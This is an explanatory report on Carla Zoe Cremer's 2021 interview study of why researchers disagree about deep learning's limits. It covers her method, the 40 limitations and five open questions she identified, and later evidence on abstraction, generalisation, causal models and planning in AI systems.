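# Carla Zoe Cremer's interview study of expert disagreement over deep learning's limits

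## How the study was done and what it set out to learn

*Deep Limitations?*, published in the journal *Progress in Artificial Intelligence* in June 2021, is Carla Zoe Cremer's interview study of why researchers disagree about the future of deep learning, the technique behind most recent progress in artificial intelligence. In 2019 and early 2020, Cremer asked 25 researchers, from machine learning specialists to philosophers, what stands between deep learning and machine intelligence at the level of an average adult. From their answers, she drew up a list of 40 limitations and identified five open scientific questions on which optimists and pessimists disagree. When the paper appeared, Cremer was a research scholar at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and an affiliate of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge.

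Cremer wanted to map the disagreement well enough that researchers could design experiments to narrow it, not to predict when machines would reach that level or whether deep learning would get them there. She thought research, rather than forecasts, would settle those two questions. How limited deep learning is matters in practice because, if current methods face few fundamental limits, AI will probably advance faster and leave less time to prepare for it. Laboratories are also already choosing research strategies that depend on the answer. Cremer contrasts OpenAI, which put its effort into scaling (giving a system more data, more computing power and more parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network), with DeepMind, which paid more attention to biology and to older methods that manipulate explicit symbols.

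### Dates without reasons

Earlier studies of expert opinion had mostly asked for dates. Cremer argues most with *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, a 2017 survey by Grace, Salvatier and colleagues. They wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 replied. Their central question was when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", a condition they called high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Each respondent gave three points on a probability curve. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's points and averaged the curves, which gave a 10% chance of HLMI within nine years of 2016 and a 50% chance within 45.

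The press widely repeated the 45-year figure, but some respondents were highly confident of HLMI within a decade, while others gave it only a 10% chance by the end of the century. The aggregate forecast was 30 years among respondents who took their first degree in Asia and 74 years among those who took it in North America. Answers also depended on how the question was phrased. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), a fuller write-up of the same data, reports that when respondents were asked for the year by which HLMI had an even chance, the median answer was 40 years away. When they were asked for the probability of HLMI in 40 years, the median answer was 30%. Even so, more than half of the respondents guessed that they disagreed "not much" with the typical researcher.

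Cremer sees this spread as a problem because such different forecasts call for different preparations, and readers who cannot see the arguments cannot tell whose estimate deserves more trust. She writes that quantitative surveys give no insight into the substance behind predictions, which is slightly too strong. The 2016 questionnaire invited respondents to explain in writing why they disagreed with their peers, and AI Impacts sorted 74 written answers to a separate question, about misunderstandings of AI research. But an online questionnaire does not let researchers ask follow-up questions about written answers.

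An older poll suggests that adding a question about methods does not help much either. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed 549 people in four groups and received 170 replies. The median date given for an even chance of machines that could do most human professions as well as a typical human was 2040. They also asked which research approaches would contribute most, and found no relevant correlation between the approaches people picked and the dates they gave.

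Cremer also objects that the samples were narrow. Grace and colleagues surveyed only researchers who had published at machine learning conferences, and Müller and Bostrom's groups, though more varied, still leaned towards computer science. Expertise in machine learning does not make someone an authority on what intelligence is, and people who study human and animal minds arguably have relevant knowledge too. Grace and colleagues partly anticipated this objection by citing a 2017 survey in which Toby Walsh asked AI and robotics experts a nearly identical question. He got medians of 2061 and 2065, close to their own comparable figure of 2057. This is fair evidence that the median date does not depend on the choice of machine learning researchers. But the comparison does not include psychologists or philosophers, and two groups can reach the same date for different reasons.

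The other complaint concerns skill. Experts without training in forecasting tend to predict badly even in their own field, and worse over long periods.

Later changes in the 45-year figure tend to support Cremer's point about reasons. Between the 2016 and 2022 rounds of the survey, the date for a 50% chance of HLMI moved only from 2061 to 2060. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, then surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023 and got a date of 2047, though individual forecasts still varied widely. The release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two surveys may explain the change, but the dates alone can't show which argument lost support.

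### What counts as deep learning, and as HLMI

Cremer defines deep learning as the end-to-end training of many-layered artificial neural networks by differentiable computation. A neural network passes its input through successive layers of simple units, and numerical weights set how strongly each unit affects those in the next layer. "Differentiable" means that we can calculate how a small change in any weight would change the error in the output, so training can nudge every weight in the direction that reduces the error. "End-to-end" means that this adjustment covers every stage from raw input to answer, without engineers designing the intermediate stages by hand.

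Cremer borrowed the term HLMI but redefined it. In her study, it means a system, or set of systems, that does as well as average adults on tests of the cognitive abilities needed for economic work. Grace and colleagues had used it for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Because Cremer's definition has no cost condition and requires only average adult performance on cognitive tests, a machine could meet it long before it met theirs. The 45-year figure is therefore not a forecast of what her interviewees were discussing. She avoided the more common label "artificial general intelligence" because she considered it too ambiguous.

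No such battery of tests for algorithms existed, and Cremer concedes that HLMI was an ill-defined fiction. She kept it as a prompt to get people talking, and thought the vagueness useful because each expert could choose which skills to measure deep learning against. But two interviewees could have had different machines in mind. Her own definition was not entirely consistent either. *Canaries in Technology Mines*, a 2020 workshop paper by Cremer and Whittlestone that used the interviews for forecasting, also set the bar at an average adult, but a footnote describes the key condition as the cognitive ability to do every task better than human workers, which is a much harder standard.

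### Who took part

Cremer used stratified sampling, dividing researchers by discipline, rank, and sector (academia or industry) and drawing from each category. She included both sectors because people who work under different incentives may see things differently. Within the categories she sampled purposively, choosing people for what they could contribute instead of at random. She looked for researchers who had given a relevant talk, written a relevant article, or worked for an organisation that tries to build or study HLMI. She preferred people who lived nearby or already knew the concept, including some whom other interviewees recommended.

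By rank the group comprised seven professors, nine postdoctoral or senior academic researchers, six researchers at companies or institutes, and three doctoral candidates. Cremer included junior people on purpose. The count by discipline differs a little between the journal article and the workshop paper of the year before:

| Field | Count in the 2021 article | Count in the 2020 workshop paper |
|---|---|---|
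| Machine learning | 8 | 9 |
| Computer science, specialising in AI | 7 | 5 |
| Cognitive psychology | 2 | 2 |
| Animal cognition | no separate entry | 1 |
| Philosophy | 3 | 3 |
| Mathematics | 2 | 2 |
| Neuroscience | 2 (computational) | 2 (one in neuro-informatics) |
| Engineering | 1 | 1 |

Both columns add up to 25. Several interviewees had worked in more than one field, including animal cognition, so the columns probably differ because of how people were labelled. In both, more than half the group came from machine learning or computer science. The sample is broader than Grace and colleagues' sample, but it leans in the same direction as the one in the Müller and Bostrom poll.

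### The interviews

Cremer met each person alone, at an office or a conference venue, for 30 to 60 minutes. She recorded the conversation and took notes during and afterwards. Participants signed a consent form and received an extended version of the HLMI definition, so that everyone was assessing deep learning against the same target. The interviews were semi-structured. Cremer worked from a guide of core questions and themes, and interviewees could answer at any length and in any direction they liked. One question was "What do you believe deep learning will never be able to do?" She also asked whether success at image recognition shows that a network understands concepts, why nobody could yet automate the discussion section of a scientific paper, and whether the interviewee saw limitations that colleagues seemed to miss.

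Cremer matched the questions to each interviewee's expertise. Philosophers did not have to comment on adversarial attacks (inputs altered, often imperceptibly, to make a network fail), nor machine learning researchers on child development. Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) explain in *Artificial Canaries* that asking machine learning researchers about the limits of a method they use every day draws on their training, while asking them to name the milestones on the way to HLMI does not.

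Cremer tried to report the arguments in a way that would not make them seem stronger or weaker for the wrong reasons. She withheld names because a famous name affects how people read a claim. She cited no supporting literature for individual arguments because a long list of references would make one look stronger than another. She included quotations from the interviews alongside her paraphrases as evidence. She also did not say which side is right, hoping that the expert community would converge on the correct arguments over time without her view steering it.

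### From transcripts to origins of disagreement

Cremer compiled the 40 limitations with fairly little interpretation. If an interviewee named a limitation outright, she added it to the list with a short paraphrase. She kept each expert's own terminology and left the list unsorted, accepting that some entries might be the same problem under two names.

Cremer used inductive content analysis, which requires judgement, to find out what divided the interviewees. In this method, the analyst reads the material without a prior theory, tags passages, and looks for recurring themes, whether stated or implied. The labels "optimist" and "pessimist" describe which way a person leaned on whether deep learning can lead to HLMI. Interviewees rarely took a definitive stance and mostly differed in how much credence they gave to each possibility.

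Cremer's treatment of abstraction shows how she coded the interviews. Abstracting means forming a representation that keeps what many cases share and drops the rest, as the concept "chair" does for individual chairs. Cremer checked whether an interviewee used the word, and whether the argument around it was more pessimistic or more optimistic. She then treated "abstraction is an origin of the disagreement" as a hypothesis and asked whether the passage supported or refuted it. If one expert argues that neural networks do not abstract and therefore have limits, and another argues that they do and therefore have potential, both arguments depend on the same unsettled fact about networks. Cremer describes abstraction as a variable with a pessimistic value in the first argument and an optimistic value in the second, and she counts a variable that appears with both values as an origin of disagreement.

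The rule suits her purpose, because evidence on whether networks abstract ought to matter to both experts. But it excludes any theme that only pessimists raise, however often they raise it, and a consideration that only one side has thought about may explain a fair amount of why people disagree. Cremer says her list of origins is not exhaustive.

### Weaknesses of the design

One person conducted the interviews, took the notes and did the coding. A second, independent coder could have shown whether someone else would find the same five origins in the transcripts. Without that check, the 40 limitations are better supported than the five origins, because interviewees stated the limitations themselves. Cremer says the list of origins is inherently subjective and invites others to add to it. Anonymity also makes outside checking harder. Quotations are identified by labels such as "P8", so a reader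 weighing a remark about cognition cannot tell whether a psychologist or an engineer made it.

The group was also socially and geographically narrow. Cremer reports a bias towards white, male researchers (23 of the 25), which she attributes to the prevalence of men in computer science and in senior academic posts. Several women but no men declined to take part. Most interviewees worked in London, Oxford, Cambridge, San Francisco or Berkeley. This geographic narrowness may matter, because Grace and colleagues found a 44-year gap between the forecasts of Asian and North American respondents. However, they grouped people by where they had studied as undergraduates, and many of the Asian respondents had since moved abroad.

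The preference for people who already knew the idea of HLMI may matter as much, because researchers who think the idea is pointless were less likely to be interviewed. In the Müller and Bostrom poll, attendees of conferences on artificial general intelligence gave a median date of 2040 for HLMI, compared with 2048 to 2050 in the other three groups. The gap is modest, but it is in the direction one would expect.

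Cremer noticed that interviewees seemed to use "abstraction", "priors" and "generalisation" in different senses, and they disagreed about what deep learning includes. Generalisation can mean doing well on new examples that resemble the training data, or on cases unlike anything in it, so two experts could agree on every experimental result and still disagree about whether networks generalise. Some of the disagreement she recorded may come from these differences in usage, and she did not try to separate it from the rest.

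The study cannot show how common a view is. Cremer selected interviewees for the variety of their arguments, so a position that five of them held might be rare in the field or close to universal. Counting is even less informative because she tailored the questions to each interviewee. If a philosopher said nothing about adversarial attacks, for example, the subject may simply not have come up. Cremer also did not check the claims against the literature, so a limitation's inclusion in the list does not establish that it was real or fundamental. She cautioned against using the interviews to estimate progress more than a few years ahead, because they concerned deep learning as it existed at the time.

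## What optimists and pessimists argued

All 25 interviewees thought deep learning was useful. They disagreed about how many obstacles stood between it and HLMI and how hard those obstacles would be to remove. Their optimism or pessimism depended largely on these estimates. The list of 40 limitations combines the whole group's answers, so no interviewee necessarily believed in all of them. The interviews ended before OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 in mid-2020, so everyone was judging earlier and much smaller systems.

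### The limitations

Cremer's list is unsorted, and the five groups in the table were added for this report for convenience. The names come from Cremer and Whittlestone, who restated 34 of the limitations as abilities that machines would need on the way to HLMI.

| Group | Abilities that interviewees found missing or too weak |
|---|---|
| Language and reasoning | grammar; reading comprehension; visual question answering; mathematical reasoning; causal reasoning; analogical reasoning; common sense; theorising and hypothesising |
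| Representation and concepts | representation; variable binding; disentanglement; concept formation; hierarchical decomposition; object permanence; positing unobservables |
| Learning and memory | flexible memory; reinterpretation; continual learning; learning from dynamic data; learning from inaccessible data; efficient learning; active learning; meta-learning; cross-domain generalisation; scalability |
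| Acting in messy environments | navigating brittle environments; context-sensitive decision making; generating valuation functions; uncertainty estimation; learning in simulation |
| Matters of another kind | interpretability; metric identification; architecture search; conscious perception |

Cremer and Whittlestone's diagram of how these abilities depend on one another has five more labels that it doesn't define: adversarial attacks, overfitting (learning chance features of the training data along with the pattern), catastrophic forgetting (losing old skills while training on new ones), environmental pressure and misguided data collection. Interviewees named adversarial attacks, which Cremer contrasts with conscious perception to show that scientists understand some entries better than others. The other four probably come from the interviews too.

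Interviewees thought deep learning could not yet reliably handle grammatical rules, follow the themes and relationships in a long story, or answer open-ended questions about a picture. Causal reasoning means identifying causes in data and generalising from them. A falling barometer regularly precedes a storm, but pushing the needle down does not bring rain. A system that has learnt only the correlation will wrongly predict that it does.

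Variable binding means attaching a symbol or placeholder to a learned representation so that a system can reuse it. Someone who grasps that if X is taller than Y then Y is shorter than X can apply the rule to any two people. Disentanglement means separating an observation into components and recombining them. After seeing red cubes and blue balls, a system should recognise a red ball. Object permanence is the knowledge that a ball still exists after it rolls behind the sofa. Positing unobservables also covers things that no picture shows directly. Cremer and Whittlestone give the example of numerosity, such as the number that three stones and three birds have in common even though it isn't a visual feature of either group.

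Flexible memory means storing knowledge so that a system can retrieve it, revise it and use it in new tasks. An assistant with flexible memory would stop suggesting lunch in London once it learnt that a colleague had moved to Leeds. Continual learning means learning from new data as it arrives, without retraining from scratch. Scalability means coping with new features without a disproportionate increase in data, parameters and computing power. The name is confusing because scaling was the optimists' remedy, while the complaint here is that scaling requires too much of these resources.

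In this list, a "brittle" environment is irregular and complex, without clear rewards or quick feedback. Running a small business is an example, since the effects of a bad decision may take a year to show. Generating valuation functions means working out immediately, from newly given rules, what counts as a good outcome. For example, if a decent chess player is told that the first player to lose all their pieces wins, they will play sensibly from the first move.

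Interpretability is people's ability to understand a network's inner workings well enough to change them, not an ability of the machine. Metric identification means choosing a measure of success that, when optimised, gets the task done as intended, and either the researcher or the machine could do this. Conscious perception, or experiencing the world from a first-person perspective, is harder to classify because Cremer defined HLMI by performance on tests. A machine could meet that definition without any experience, unless some of the tested abilities depend on it, and nobody knows whether they do.

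Some of the forty limitations on the list overlap. Cremer and Whittlestone point out that representation looks close to variable binding, and cross-domain generalisation to analogical reasoning. Continual learning and learning from dynamic data are also hard to tell apart. If several limitations share a cause, one advance could remove them together, though there may also be limitations that no interviewee had noticed. Cremer called the list a temporary best estimate and added that some entries apply to AI research in general, not just to deep learning.

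### The optimists' case

Optimists argued from the success of deep networks, which had found useful representations of their environment without the domain knowledge that engineers had spent decades building into AI systems by hand. A method that does not depend on what people already know is attractive because it might also work where people know very little.

Much of deep learning's progress had come from more data and computing power, and optimists warned against underestimating how much more these could bring. They thought a large enough system might develop qualitatively new abilities, such as reasoning or planning, without anyone designing them in. "I think existing techniques would certainly work given evolutionary amounts of compute," said the interviewee labelled P8, presumably meaning roughly the computation involved in all of biological evolution. Nobody could afford such a computer,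 so the remark alone is little guide to what is practical. P8 expected some ingenuity, some good ideas and much more computing power, but otherwise business as usual.

Optimists also found it plausible that researchers already had all the foundational insights and had stumbled on the core components of intelligence in deep learning. The remaining work would then be incremental. P21's example was to apply attention mechanisms (which let a network weight some parts of its input more heavily than others) to graph structures and train the result on code hosted on GitHub. P21 thought this sort of progress would lead to superintelligence without first requiring a theory of why deep learning works.

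When pessimists pointed to a missing piece such as grammar or disentangled representations, optimists answered either that deep learning would acquire it or that intelligence did not need it. This position is hard to refute, since optimists can declare a skill unnecessary after a network fails to learn it. Cremer's definition of HLMI somewhat limits which skills they can dismiss, because it requires a machine to pass any test that average adults pass, by whatever method.

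### The pessimists' case

Pessimists thought that essential insights were missing and that research might need a new paradigm. They thought deep learning had not captured the core of intelligence and could not generalise, use language and reason, or form abstract, disentangled representations. They often drew on what they knew about animal minds. P23 said that anyone who had studied cognition and language could see many things deep learning was not doing, and compared the expectation of continued progress to religious faith.

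Few pessimists believed that data and computing power would produce new skills by themselves, but much of their objection to scaling concerned the resources it would require. To them, each new feature seemed to require disproportionately more data, which would make scaling infeasible or very inefficient even if it worked in principle. A pessimist could therefore accept P8's remark about evolutionary amounts of compute and remain a pessimist. On this point, the two sides disagreed about how quickly the required resources grow.

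Past success did little to persuade the pessimists, because researchers might have solved the easy problems first. "My hunch is that deep learning isn't going anywhere," said P10, who thought it worked well for fairly well-defined tasks with plenty of computing power and labelled data (examples that come with the right answer). Many tasks that people care about are not like that. Outside the interviews, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reported in *Deep Learning* (2018), a critique of the field, that Geoffrey Hinton had become "deeply suspicious" of back-propagation because of its reliance on labelled data. Hinton had helped pioneer back-propagation, the procedure that works out how to adjust each weight in a network.

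The pessimists' argument about human labels was weak even then, because a network can also learn without them by predicting parts of its own input, such as the next word of a text. By mid-2021, Melanie Mitchell's generally sceptical paper *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* listed this method, called self-supervised learning, among the developments reviving optimism.

Pessimists also doubted that trial and error could find an ill-defined goal. P2 said that if you think you can build a solution without knowing what the problem is, "you probably think you can do AI". Trial and error needs some way to tell whether the last attempt came closer, and researchers had no agreed definition of intelligence to measure against. Pessimists said that ineffective benchmarks made this worse, as did the failure to publish negative results, which kept researchers from learning from one another's failures. Evolution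 complicates this argument because it produced intelligence by trial and error without any definition. But it took an enormous number of trials, which brings back the complaint about the resources required.

### Two readings of the same uncertainty

Both sides believed that their own view took better account of how little anyone knows. P8 argued that some models of the world give a 50% chance of building HLMI within ten years. Anyone who puts the overall chance at 0.1% can give those models a combined weight of at most 0.2%, since half of 0.2% is 0.1%. That person must therefore be at least 99.8% sure that the models are wrong. P8 found this far too confident for people who also call long-term progress highly uncertain. The arithmetic is right, but the argument works only if the 50% models deserve more than a tiny weight, which a pessimist would dispute.

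Pessimists stressed how hard intelligence is to study, and a poor understanding of intelligence is also a reason to doubt that deep learning will produce it. Mitchell similarly argued in print that predictions about human-level AI reflect people's biases and their poor understanding of intelligence.

### The five open questions

Cremer identifies five origins of disagreement beneath these general attitudes. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) lists all five under the heading of whether deep learning is enough. The writers named below published their arguments separately from Cremer's study, so their words should not be read as interview responses.

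Cremer asks, "Do current artificial neural networks (ANNs) form abstract representations effectively?" Optimists can point to image recognition as a good example. Successive layers of a network turn pixels into representations that vary less and less with position, size or lighting, until very different pictures of chairs produce similar activity in the last layers. This is at least a mechanical version of forming the concept "chair".

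The pessimist can answer that higher-order concepts are different. Marcus had conjectured five years before his 2018 critique that deep learning would struggle with ideas such as "sibling" and "identical to", and he thought many of his early concerns still held. These concepts are relations, and no visual feature is common to all pairs of siblings. According to *Deep learning – deeper flaws?*, a 2018 post on the blog Thinking Complete, he also complained that people can learn an abstraction from a verbal definition while deep learning needs thousands of examples.

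This dispute is mainly about what networks do, so experiments on networks should be able to narrow it. The word "effectively" makes this harder, because a network that forms the right concept after a million examples partly supports each side. Cremer suggested measuring degrees of abstraction and testing whether they rise with computing power, which would also test the optimists' hopes for scaling.

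The question "Should ANNs' ability to generalise inspire optimism about deep learning?" calls for a judgement about results that both sides could accept. Optimists were often impressed by how well networks performed on test data, the examples held back from training. But test examples usually come from the same source as the training examples. Mitchell describes the resulting problem of shortcut learning, in which a system picks up statistical associations that give correct answers for the wrong reasons. For example, a classifier trained on pictures of cows in fields may be responding to the grass, in which case it would pass a test on similar pictures but fail to recognise a cow on a beach.

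Daniel Elton took a mixed position in *Applying Deutsch's concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience* (2020). He expected brute-force fitting to large datasets to achieve a lot as data and computing power grew, but argued that it would never manage some kinds of extrapolation beyond the data. The disagreement is chiefly about what intelligence needs. Generalising to cases like those in a very large training set might be enough for HLMI if tests of economically useful abilities mostly contain such cases, but not if ordinary work keeps producing cases unlike anything that came before.

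Cremer combines three disputes when she asks whether it is "necessary, possible and feasible" to use deep learning to construct "compressed, causal, explanatory models of the environment". She takes the idea from Brenden Lake and colleagues' 2017 paper *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, which contrasts building such models with recognising patterns. A compressed model covers many observations with a few principles. A causal model can also be used to predict what would happen if something changed. A doctor who understands how an infection produces a fever can reason about an untried drug, while someone who has only learnt which symptoms occur together cannot. Marcus gave the link between diseases and their symptoms as an example of something deep learning had no way to represent.

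In *Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like Abilities?* (2017), the computer scientist Adnan Darwiche expressed the pessimists' doubt that a method without explicit modelling or sophisticated reasoning could be enough for human-level intelligence. He appealed to scientific intuition, which is weak evidence by itself. Elton gives more of an argument, using the physicist David Deutsch's idea that a good explanation is hard to vary. The tilt of the Earth's axis is a good explanation of the seasons because changing its details would spoil it, whereas almost any detail of a myth about a grieving goddess could be changed and the myth would still explain them. Elton argues that extrapolating far beyond the data depends on hard-to-vary explanations, which fitting a curve does not provide.

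An optimist can reply that networks will build causal models because such models improve prediction, or that a machine can manage without them. These replies contradict each other, but Cremer grouped arguments by the side they supported, not by whether they were compatible. Arguments about necessity concern what intelligence needs, those about possibility concern what networks can do, and those about feasibility concern cost, so evidence on one question does not settle the other two. Cremer wanted researchers to define which predictions by a network would show that it had built a causal model. Otherwise, both sides could conclude that the same experiment supported their view.

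The dispute over whether planning will emerge is mostly about feasibility. Cremer asks if complex enough environments will lead deep learning algorithms to develop "the capacity for hierarchical, long-term reasoning and planning". Hierarchical planning breaks a distant goal into smaller ones, as a traveller breaks a trip abroad into booking, packing and getting to the airport. The optimistic idea is that training will push systems towards planning if only those that plan can succeed in their environment.

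François Chollet, who created the deep learning library Keras, had taken the opposite view in *The limitations of deep learning*, a post on the Keras blog. He argued that the deep learning of the time could not do long-term planning, or anything else that requires reasoning, even with vast amounts of data. For example, he wrote, a network trained on millions of descriptions of software features, along with the code engineers wrote for each, still could not read a new description and produce the codebase. P21, by contrast, expected nearly the same experiment, training on code, to lead towards superintelligence.

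Most cases are less clear-cut. An agent that wins a game may have learnt rules of thumb that merely resemble planning, so Cremer proposed tests to distinguish the two and a search for games that agents can win only through higher-order reasoning and planning. The phrase "sufficiently complex" also makes the claim hard to test. If agents fail to plan, an optimist can ask for a richer environment, so the claim is testable only if someone specifies the required complexity in advance.

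Cremer's remaining question is "Will deep learning support and require learning by intervening in a complex, real environment?" Intervening means acting and seeing what happens. Observation alone often cannot separate causes from correlations. For example, a barometer's needle falls before a storm, but moving the needle by hand doesn't change the weather, which shows that the needle doesn't cause the storm.

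Whether deep learning can support this kind of learning depends on what the networks can do and on how many trials they need. Researchers had already combined deep networks with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions. This method suits games and simulations because a system can fail in them millions of times at little expense. A robot in a real kitchen cannot fail that often without much greater expense, and the problem grows with the number of trials a method needs for each skill.

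Whether HLMI requires intervention is a question about intelligence. An optimist might say that recorded data already contain the results of countless human experiments, or that a good simulator would be enough. The entry on learning in simulation suggests that at least one interviewee doubted that simulation would suffice. A need for real intervention would count against deep learning only if networks couldn't learn from a practical number of trials, so two people could agree that intervention is necessary and still disagree about deep learning's prospects.

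## How the five questions look after years of scaling

In 2021, Cremer and several readers argued online about whether her paper was already out of date. The pseudonymous writer Gwern objected that the interviews predated GPT-3 and OpenAI's image generator DALL-E, and that some of the quotations already sounded dated. Gwern made fun of P21's mention of convolutions, an older network design, but thought P21 was right about training on code. Cremer replied that nobody's position had rested on a few papers, so a year of progress could not decide between them. She added that both sides relied partly on worldviews that no experiment could yet refute. In 2023, another reader reviewed the list of limitations and concluded that deep learning had already overcome most of them, giving grammar as an example.

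Gwern and the 2023 reader focused on what systems could do, while Cremer was defending a disagreement about how systems work and how far that approach will take them. New abilities alone may not settle that disagreement. Another commenter predicted little trouble with abstraction, generalisation or causal models, but was less sure about planning and intervention, because suitable training data seemed hard to get.

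### Abstraction

Much of the evidence on abstraction comes from puzzles with coloured grids. François Chollet, who had argued on the Keras blog that deep learning could not reason, published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The best program in a 2024 competition solved about 54% of its test puzzles. OpenAI later tested a pre-release version of o3, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reports that it solved 76% of a different set at low effort and 88% at high effort. Chollet called the result "a genuine breakthrough".

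A correct grid does not show which concept a model used to produce it. To find out, Beger and colleagues, including Melanie Mitchell, asked three models for the rule as well as the answer on 480 easier puzzles from a collection called ConceptARC. Each puzzle is based on one simple concept, such as inside and outside. At medium effort, o3 solved 77.1% of the puzzles when the grids were encoded as numbers, while people who saw them as pictures solved 73.0%. But the best models' rules captured the intended concept considerably less often than people's rules did. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the number that encoded each colour, and removing the first two. This rule fits the examples, but the colour numbers are arbitrary.

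When the puzzles were shown as pictures instead of numbers, o3's accuracy fell to 5.6%, or to 29.2% if it could run Python code. A substantial share of the models' rules still captured the right idea, but the models failed to apply them. Accuracy therefore overstated the models' grasp of the concepts when the puzzles were given as numbers and understated it when they were given as pictures. The comparison with people is imperfect because the human participants supplied rules only for puzzles they solved.

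Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, generated 1,600 new puzzles on the same 16 concepts, which removes the worry that models had been trained on answers published online. The best open-weight model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, produced 63.5% of the grids correctly, with 83% on puzzles about centres but only 36% on "same and different" and 33% on counting. Gary Marcus had singled out "identical to" as a concept that would be hard for deep learning, and the low score on "same and different" is consistent with his conjecture.

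Mondorf and colleagues also examined the models' internal representations. Puzzles that call for the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, produced similar representations even when their rules and scenes differed a lot. The representations grouped much less well by broader concepts such as inside and outside. So the models had formed stable abstractions, but mostly of a different kind from those the designers used to organise the benchmark.

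Similar representations could still be a by-product that plays no part in producing the answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic addressed this objection more directly in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a study of the company's Claude models. They asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese and found overlapping features for smallness and oppositeness across the three languages. When they replaced the "opposite" feature with one for synonyms, the model gave a synonym instead. These results make it hard to deny outright that networks abstract. Pessimists can still say that networks often pick the wrong abstraction or cannot apply the right one reliably, and the grid experiments support both claims.

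### Generalisation

New mathematics problems are a good test of generalisation because a model cannot have memorised the answers. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Two months earlier, *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) had described a system for research problems. Language models propose programs, an automatic evaluator scores them, and the system builds on the best. On more than 50 open problems, it matched the best known solution about 75% of the time and improved on it about 20% of the time. AI systems have since proved theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades.

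A network that only repeated its training data could not do this. It is less clear how far the results go beyond the training data, because there is no agreed way to measure how different two problems are. Human mathematicians also combine familiar techniques in unfamiliar orders, so if the standard is an average adult, it is a weak objection that a new proof may do the same.

Pessimists had better evidence in 2023, when Dziri and colleagues found that GPT-4 multiplied three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time but four-digit numbers only 4% of the time. A person who knows the method can use it on longer numbers. In January 2025, Quanta Magazine reported that other researchers had proved hard limits on how well transformers, the architecture of most language models, can solve problems that combine several steps, and that ways around these limits increasingly looked like short-term fixes.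 That assessment has not held up well, because the limits apply to a fixed amount of computation, and a model can do more computation by writing out intermediate steps.

Memorisation still accounts for some of language models' performance. In a 2024 update, *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* rejected the idea that the models learn only superficial correlations, but estimated that memorisation accounted for 20% to 60% of performance on most tasks. The figure is the drop in performance when researchers rewrite problems so that models cannot have seen them. It may overstate memorisation, because a rewritten problem can also be harder.

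Reliability is the other weak point. Mondorf and colleagues tested each rule on ten new grids, and even the best model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. It solved 63.5% of the individual grids. If its errors had been random, it would have gotten all ten right on only about 1% of the puzzles, so it had clearly learned some rules. The test is also harsh. A model that had learned every rule but got one grid in twenty wrong would complete only 60% of the puzzles, though an employer would still care about those errors.

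### Causal models

Two results from 2025 seem to support opposite conclusions. In the first, *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues proved that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learnt a model that predicts what its actions will do. Their proof shows how to extract the model from the agent's choices. For example, if pressing a button sometimes opens a door, a researcher can have the agent choose between two goals, making the door open at most three times in ten presses or making it open more than three times. A competent agent's choice shows which outcome it treats as more likely. Repeating this with different numbers narrows down the probability that a press opens the door. The better the agent performs and the longer its goals, the more accurate the extracted model must be.

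This is relevant to the optimists' hope that systems will learn causal models without anyone building them in, since a model of what actions do is causal in a basic sense. But the theorem assumes that the agent can observe its environment completely, and it does not cover agents that pursue only immediate results. It also does not require the model to be compressed or explanatory, so a huge table of probabilities would satisfy it.

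Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested for the compressed kind in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They trained a transformer to predict planets' orbits in simulated solar systems, which it did very accurately. Then they trained it further to predict the forces acting on the planets and searched for the formula that best described its output. Newton's law makes gravity depend on the masses of two bodies and the distance between them. The formula they found was nonsense, and it changed with the sample of solar systems. The network had apparently learned rules of thumb for particular cases.

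The two results are compatible because the orbit network never acted or pursued goals, so the theorem does not apply to it. A pessimist can fairly conclude that accurate prediction does not guarantee an explanation, which was Daniel Elton's point about fitting curves. An optimist can answer that this was a small network trained on one narrow kind of data, and that few average adults could derive Newton's law from a list of positions. In terms of Cremer's phrase "necessary, possible and feasible", the theorem makes some causal model necessary for broadly capable agents, while the orbit experiment shows that a network can do well on its training objective without learning an explanatory one.

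### Planning

The best evidence that planning can emerge comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets and can make a level unsolvable with one careless push. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined a network that had learnt the game from rewards, with no planning procedure built in. By applying simple classifiers to the network's internal activity, they could tell several moves in advance which way it would push each box. The plan formed over successive steps of computation, and routes that would fail disappeared from it. When the researchers wrote a different route into the activity, the network tended to follow it.

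Cremer had asked for a test that separates planning from rules of thumb that resemble it, and this comes close. But the network's design let it compute repeatedly before each move, and Sokoban is a small environment with fixed rules.

Language models plan too, at least over short stretches. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, a summary of the Anthropic research, describes how Claude writes rhyming verse by picking the rhyming word first and then writing the line that leads to it. In one example, when the researchers suppressed the planned word "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". Nobody had trained Claude specifically to plan ahead, and training to predict the next word might seem to discourage planning.

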